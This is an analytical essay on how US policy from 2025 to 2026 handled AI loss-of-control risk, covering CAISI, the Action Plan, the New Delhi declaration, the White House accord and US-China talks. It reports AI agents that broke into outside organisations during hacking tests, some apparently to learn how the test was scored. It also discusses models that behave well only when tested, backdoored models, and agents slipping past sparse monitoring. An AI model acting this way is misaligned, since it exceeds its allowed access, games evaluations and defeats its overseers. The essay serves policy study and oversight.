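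The two January orders help explain the American delegation's conduct at the Paris summit. Trump had attacked diversity programmes and climate policy in the first order and "social agendas" in the second, and the delegation reportedly objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The administration had a written position on those subjects before the summit and apparently followed it. Neither order included a position on loss of control.

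### The institute between February and May

In the weeks after Paris it was unclear whether AISI would survive. On 20 February, Axios (2025) reported objections to expected staff cuts. Jim Secreto, former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, argued that even an administration with different policies would need nonpartisan technical staff to carry them out. Fortune (2025) suggested that deep cuts to the institute would be inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing.

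Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) made a commercial case for keeping the institute. It argued that companies scare customers away when they rush untrustworthy models to market without enough testing, and that reviewing models before release therefore supports American leadership. This argument could appeal to an administration that cared about dominance, and it did not require anyone to believe that loss of control was a risk.

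According to Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, NIST also deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside partners in the institute's research agreements. It told the partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Smith, who teaches responsible AI at Berkeley, was relaying a Wired report, so her article does not independently confirm it.

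The report is probably accurate, because "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" both come from the policy statement in Order 14179, where NIST officials would have looked for new wording. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also found that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April.

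The deletions are weaker evidence about loss of control. NIST removed the terms from a list of skills, which is different from forbidding research on a subject. "AI safety" also covers problems ranging from faulty chatbots to human extinction. Smith's complaint was about fairness. She argued that models that work worse for some groups are defective products, and that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for such defects.

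NIST continued to drop the word "safety". FedScoop reported in 2026 that the AI Safety Consortium, the group of outside organisations that Raimondo had announced at the time of Bletchley, would become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST (2026) said that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and that it was restarting a task group on chemical and biological security.

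### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the renamed body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would remain part of NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests and serve as the industry's main contact in government. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned in February about the loss of technical staff. He now welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as Chris MacKenzie reported for the group.

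CAISI would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, and would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This sentence matters most for loss of control, but the department did not explain "demonstrable". It could mean that the harm has already happened, or that testers can show a model has a dangerous ability. The second meaning fits all three examples, while the first fits cyberattacks but not chemical weapons, since no well-known chemical attack had depended on AI.

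Biden's October memorandum had listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" among the risks for AISI to test. The Commerce Department's announcement of CAISI listed the first three in the same order but left out autonomy, the only one closely connected to loss of control. Because the announcement introduced its list with "such as", CAISI could still test for autonomy, though it was no longer directed to. The omission may only have been meant to shorten the list.

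The department was more willing to suspect a model itself if it was foreign. CAISI would look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes a system's behavior when it meets a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software for most customers but insert a flaw whenever the code appears to belong to an American power company.

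The power company would then be running a system that secretly acted against the company's intent. To the company, this would resemble loss of control, but the system would be doing what its maker wanted. The department was worried about sabotage by a foreign government or developer, and did not suggest that an American model might hide its behaviour from its own developer. Still, some of the same tests would be useful for both problems, because both involve behaviour that a model does not show under ordinary inspection.

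Lutnick talked mainly about deregulation. He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick probably meant that he would discard the standards he considered bogus and keep the real ones, but he did not specify which.

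CAISI also received the task of representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its predecessor had hosted the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes seven months earlier.

### The Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), on 23 July (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Its 30 sections cover subjects including electricity, factories, open models and exports. The introduction quotes Vance's Paris speech on the dangers of "onerous regulation".

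The officials who signed the introduction wanted to prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The second aim is broad enough to include loss of control. "Unforeseen" would be an odd word for a risk that the United States had already recognised at Bletchley and Seoul, though "emerging" might fit.

The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk, but not references to loss of control. Where the plan applies the word "alignment" to models, it means whether Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

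Several passages bear on whether the model itself can be dangerous.

| Subject of the passage | Danger | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier evaluations | Cyberattacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities" | The model's capabilities, with foreign adversaries as the likely users |
| Foreign AI systems | Backdoors "and other malicious behavior" | The model, probably because its maker planned it |
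| Biosecurity | Harmful pathogens | "Malicious actors" |
| Incident response | AI systems that fail and disrupt services or infrastructure | Unspecified, and could include the model |
| Interpretability and control | Behaviour that people cannot explain or predict | The model |

In the passage on frontier evaluations, the White House first warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", which could include risks that don't involve a human attacker. The next sentence narrows the concern to who has the technology, saying that the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries "will possess". CAISI is supposed to run the tests with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. No agency has the job of testing whether models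 evade oversight.

Bullock (2025) put this section first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* and cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how departments carried it out.

The section on interpretability, control and robustness goes further than anything else the administration wrote in these months. Interpretability is research into why a model produces a particular output, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. The White House acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which can make their behaviour hard to predict. This problem can arise without the involvement of a criminal or foreign government. The governments at Bletchley had started from almost the same observation when they wrote about unintended issues of control.

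They went on to warn of catastrophic harm. The White House instead concludes that unpredictable AI is hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake", and that research would let the country use AI to the fullest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also summarised the section as a response to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems for national security. The danger the section describes is that a system might behave unexpectedly when lives are at stake. The White House does not suggest that a model might deceive its operators or resist correction.

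The section has three recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The government's next research strategy would prioritise the same subjects. Several departments would organise a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

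The drafters did not define "control". Safety researchers often use "AI control" for safeguards meant to work even if a model is actively trying to get around them. If the drafters meant this, the government had decided to fund direct work against loss of control. But "control systems" might also mean ordinary tools for steering a model, and "use control" suggests limits on who can operate it. The drafters probably knew the research term, since they placed it between interpretability and robustness, but the reasons they gave would support any of these meanings.

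Commentators disagreed about how significant the section was. Americans for Responsible Innovation treated interpretability and control as central to the plan, which seems too generous for one section of 30, with three recommendations and no budget. *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, understated the section by listing interpretability and model behaviour among the subjects the plan overlooked, although it was fair to ask whether the government would need to do more. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) was more precise, arguing that the White House had recognised part of the "black box" problem in existing systems but had not considered how much worse it might become with systems that matched or exceeded human intelligence.

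The White House complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas contrary to American values. It named the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, but not the AI summits, apart from the reference to Vance's speech. The plan told the State and Commerce Departments to argue for approaches that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Neither president told his diplomats to raise loss of control, though Biden's order did tell them to discuss risk.

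### The dispute over "demonstrable risks"

Lutnick defended the change by saying that earlier officials had disguised censorship and regulation as national security. This describes AISI poorly, since it relied on voluntary access to models and had left bias out of its main guidance. The accusation fits Biden's executive order better, because the order imposed reporting duties.

By Smith's account, the institute's research agreement had encouraged partners to look for bias and discrimination. A defender of Lutnick could reply that government pressure about bias can lead to pressure about speech. That may be a reason to stop the work on bias, but it is not a reason to stop testing autonomy, because checking whether a model will copy itself to another server does not censor anyone.

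A better defence is that government should test what it can measure. Chemists can compare the help a model gives in making a nerve agent with what a person could find in a library, and officials can act on the result and companies can dispute it. Loss of control was much harder to assess in this way, and the International AI Safety Report had found that existing systems were incapable of causing it. An official with a small staff could reasonably give it lower priority than chemical weapons.

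The word "demonstrable" seems to have attracted little specific criticism in print, but one objection is that loss of control may be difficult to demonstrate before it causes harm. If a model can recognise a test and behave well for its duration, passing the test is weak evidence of safety. An agency that tests only for risks it can already demonstrate will also not run the experiments that might demonstrate others.

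Defenders can answer that if a clean test never counts as reassurance, no amount of testing would let an agency move on, and that the same exemption could be claimed for almost any speculative danger. They can also point out that others were working on the problem. Companies and the British institute could study loss of control, and CAISI could add it to its list once they had convincing evidence. From July, defenders could also cite the Action Plan, which included a separate research programme on control. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a post by someone who had worked on the plan, described the aim as laying foundations with "the tools we have in front of us now".

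Critics can reasonably reply that nobody holds the other risks to so strict a standard. Testers treat a model's ability to help with some of the steps of a chemical attack as a warning, and they call the risk demonstrable before any attack has happened. Researchers had already produced similar warnings about loss of control, including the experiments with a simulated oversight mechanism. A DARPA research programme also cannot replace testing, because it might take years and would not require anyone to examine a new model before its release.

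The critics are right about the "demonstrable" standard, but the word did less damage than the omission of loss of control from the June statement's list of risks. Applied consistently, the standard would allow CAISI to test whether a model can copy itself, deceive its supervisors or avoid being shut down. Officials who wanted to run such tests could have justified them under the statement, but those who didn't would no longer have had to explain why they were ignoring a public instruction from Lutnick's department.

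## The New Delhi summit and the White House accord, 2026

By July 2025 the Trump administration had dropped AI autonomy from its public list of risks for the Commerce Department to test for, although its Action Plan still recommended research on control. In 2026 it endorsed two further texts. Governments adopted the first at the AI summit in New Delhi in February. Trump and six technology executives signed the second at the White House on 29 September, after AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

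### The New Delhi Declaration

The non-binding New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it. The official release, quoted by ThePrint (2026), listed 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. NewsX (2026) reported that Britain, which like the United States had declined to sign in Paris, also endorsed the declaration.

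The declaration has seven pillars: democratising AI resources; economic growth and social good; secure and trusted AI; AI for science; access for social empowerment; human capital; and resilient, efficient and innovative systems. Most are about who benefits from AI. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft for member states, likewise opens with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary.

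None of the pillars is about people losing control of AI. "Secure and trusted AI" comes closest, but it is as general as the Paris phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Judging by its pillars, the declaration continued the shift away from that topic that France had begun.

### Kratsios on "speculative risks"

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. Under secretaries from the State and Commerce Departments accompanied him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his speech on the Friday, before the declaration appeared, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as reported in Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

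The full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), also criticises the way other governments talk about AI. Kratsios approved of the change in the summits' titles from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He said too many international forums still had a "general atmosphere of fear", and named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example.

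He argued that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had already argued in Paris that such policy protects established companies. The point about developing countries was better suited to New Delhi, where many delegates wanted easier access to AI.

Kratsios contrasted these speculative risks with "concrete opportunities", but some of those opportunities, including "unprecedented prosperity", were also forecasts. Someone worried about loss of control could fairly ask why a predicted benefit counts as concrete when a predicted danger does not. Kratsios could answer that people already use AI productively, while it has not yet caused a catastrophe. That is a reason to give the benefits more weight today, but it does not establish how likely the danger is.

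The only "risk-focused obsessions" he named were climate and equity. He did not mention misalignment, biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the speech does not show which other risks he considered speculative. He used "control" to mean the power of governments over people or a country's ownership of its data and infrastructure. He warned, for example, that excessive concern about safety could lead to "tyrannical control".

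Kratsios compared AI with nuclear technology, as Raimondo had at Bletchley. She had used it as a model for cooperation between rivals, whereas he described nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world had left unused for decades, and did not want the same to happen to AI.

One announcement in the speech did concern AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves. Kratsios said the government was creating an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop "open, and secure" standards for them. He presented it as a way to give the public confidence in the technology and did not suggest that an agent might escape its operators' control.

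### Why Washington signed this time

Kratsios rejected global governance on Friday, but the US government had endorsed a global declaration by Saturday night. He had also told other countries not to join "purely symbolic" international efforts, a description that fits many summit declarations.

The two positions are compatible if "global governance" means binding rules or an international regulator, because the New Delhi text creates neither. The Indian government's statement, as NewsX reported it, also stressed national sovereignty, which had been the main theme of Kratsios's speech. He wanted each country to build its own AI capability from the best available components, many of them American. Brookings noted that his speech took into account that many other countries wanted sovereign AI.

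The Paris text appealed less to Washington, which reportedly objected mainly to its language on inclusion, sustainability and multilateralism. The New Delhi declaration kept some of that language. Fortune described its principles as "inclusive, human-centric AI development", so the word "inclusive" alone cannot have made a text unacceptable to Washington. But the title no longer contained the word, and the seven pillars mention efficient systems where the Paris title had "sustainable".

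The setting probably also helped. Kratsios had come to India with an export programme, new financing for developing countries and a volunteer corps to help them use American AI. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed the host of an event where he was looking for customers, and the endorsement required very little of him. This is only an inference from the timing, but it would also help explain why Britain signed, since its complaints about the Paris text had differed from the American ones.

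The endorsement also counts against some explanations for the refusal in Paris. If the Trump administration had decided to abandon multilateral statements altogether, as the analysis in Worldcrunch suggested, it would not have joined one with China, Russia and the European Union a year later. Wording on loss of control cannot explain the difference either, because the Paris text had none and the New Delhi text appears to have had none.

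### The review framework of June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It sets up a voluntary framework under which the government can review the most powerful models, which it calls covered frontier models, before their release. PPC Land (2026) called this a "full circle" after Trump's revocation of Biden's order 17 months earlier.

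That comparison goes too far, because Biden had imposed a duty to report, while Trump asked for cooperation. The stated purposes also differ. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes three of Trump's: hardening government and private computer systems against "external threats", protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, and developing the country's own AI capabilities. The first two concern hostile outsiders, and none of the three concerns a model that acts against its own developer.

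In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. The secrecy also left the public unable to check whether reviewers would look for models that deceive their overseers or only for those that help with attacks.

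### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

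These incidents came closer to loss of control than the laboratory experiments researchers had previously relied on. The agents entered systems their developers had not meant them to enter, and OpenAI established only a week after the attack that its own agents were probably responsible. The failure was in detecting and preventing the behaviour, but OpenAI could still act to contain the agents once it knew.

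Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, tied the accord's clause on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also described the accord as following reports of rogue agents. No official appears to have publicly cited the incidents as a reason for the clause, but a connection is likely given the timing and the wording, which describes almost exactly what had happened two months before.

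### What the accord asks of companies

The full name of the document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and is Trump's preferred term for it, though researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than any human. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

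The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the page. It begins with each company's responsibility to ensure that its technology "behaves as intended" and that it finds and resolves any problems promptly. The companies then accept four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
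2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This is close to how large companies organise their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee. Most references to "controls" in the accord have this business meaning. They describe a company's procedures and do not by themselves indicate whether people can stop a model.

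The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a single method of testing. CAISI has no role in any of the four layers.

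### Loss of control under another name

The first layer is the one most plausibly about loss of control. It lists the three "demonstrable" risks from the announcement of CAISI and adds the model's own conduct.

| Text | Attacks and weapons | The system's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | "System autonomy" |
| Announcement of CAISI, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Not listed |
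| White House accord, September 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats | Models that hack "in unintended ways" |

Trump and the companies described behaviour more specifically than Biden's officials had. In their sentence, the model itself does the hacking, and the problem is that nobody intended it to. They also used "alignment" in roughly its research sense, unlike the drafters of the Action Plan.

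Suppose a company asks an agent to attack a copy of its own network, and the agent gets into a supplier's real server instead. This would be an accident if the agent mistook the server for part of the exercise, and misalignment if it had enough information to tell the difference but continued because the server helped it score well. The engineers have not lost control if they notice and shut the agent down in five minutes, but they have if it has copied itself elsewhere and they cannot find it.

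The accord covers all of these cases because in each the agent has accessed a system in an unintended way. It can also cover misuse, such as when a customer gets a model to attack a bank against the model developer's wishes. The clause therefore prohibits more than loss of control.

It is also incomplete, because it does not address whether people can stop the system. The signatories came near this when they promised to resolve problems promptly, but they assumed that companies could. They did not promise to keep a working means of shutting a model down, and they set no level of risk at which a company should pause its work. The four commitments also do not mention deception of human overseers, the subject of the clause in Biden's order.

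The audits have a related weakness. The outside evaluator assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", which is different from whether they are good enough. If a company's monitor checks one in every thousand of an agent's actions, an auditor could confirm that it does so even while the agent breaks into something during the other 999. A demanding auditor would surely object, and the companies have promised to develop shared standards, but the text does not specify whether auditors must judge if the controls are good enough.

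The accord names the risk of a system acting against its developers' intent, but mostly leaves out the part of loss of control in which they cannot stop it. It still differs strikingly from the New Delhi summit.

| Question | New Delhi Declaration | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name loss of control? | Apparently not | In part, as unintended behaviour and unintended hacking |
| Where does it locate the cause? | No cause is apparent from the pillars | In the system's capabilities and its "alignment" |
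| Does it attach any action? | Voluntary cooperation, with none apparent on control | Yes. Companies promise monitoring, audits and board oversight |
| Did the United States endorse it? | Yes | Trump signed it, but the duties fall on companies |

Trump's signature makes the accord better evidence of the government's position than the company commitments at Seoul, which the Biden administration only noted, but it does not show who proposed the wording. If the companies wrote the clause on hacking, Trump may have accepted it as a sensible promise from them without thinking of it as a government definition of risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

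### Talks with China

Trump had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington a few days earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI safety. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to hold talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to begin by November.

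The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement instead referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). This looks like a disagreement about what to call the talks more than about their substance.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The phrase about human judgment is broader than anything in the accord. It could refer to models that evade their overseers, or simply to keeping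 important decisions with people.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both accounts.

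Xi's wording is closer to loss of control, because it applies to AI in general. Bessent's rule limits which decisions commanders may hand to a machine. A missile system that selects its own targets could break the rule and still be easy to switch off, and the rule would not cover a misaligned model in a civilian laboratory. It would still reduce the damage that a faulty military system could do before anyone intervened.

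The phrase comes from Xinhua's report of what Xi said to Trump, so it does not prove a joint commitment. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

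The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates from the same period. It favours an approach that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation" and emphasises critical minerals, energy and chip production. Vance had used the phrase "AI opportunity" in Paris, and the priorities resemble those that Kratsios took to New Delhi. However, the opening refers only to "the undersigned", so the resemblance alone does not make the statement American policy.

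### Trump's refusal to slow down

None of this persuaded Trump that AI companies should slow down. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Cybernews reported in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* that he also said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology. He had agreed to the talks with China only days before, and seems to have found an exchange of warnings acceptable but considered common rules a threat to the American lead.

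He said much the same to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that he called AI almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that people would have to manage very carefully. He opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that might control or restrain the technology. He did not specify the bad elements, so it is unclear whether they included loss of control.

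An executive order of 29 September told departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* pointed out that the technology had not changed with the name. The definition could still have practical effects. If it included the evasion of human oversight, it would restore something that Trump had revoked on his first day in office.

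On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None are from the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based. Trump told the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

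The group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so its deadline was the start of February 2027. Its charter, as Cybernews relayed from the Wall Street Journal, also covers how the government learns of AI-related "breaches, hacks and other incidents" and how it should respond. This provision is the closest the administration came to an official response to the summer's break-ins. It would help officials react after an agent had entered someone else's system, but it leaves keeping the agent out to the company that built it.
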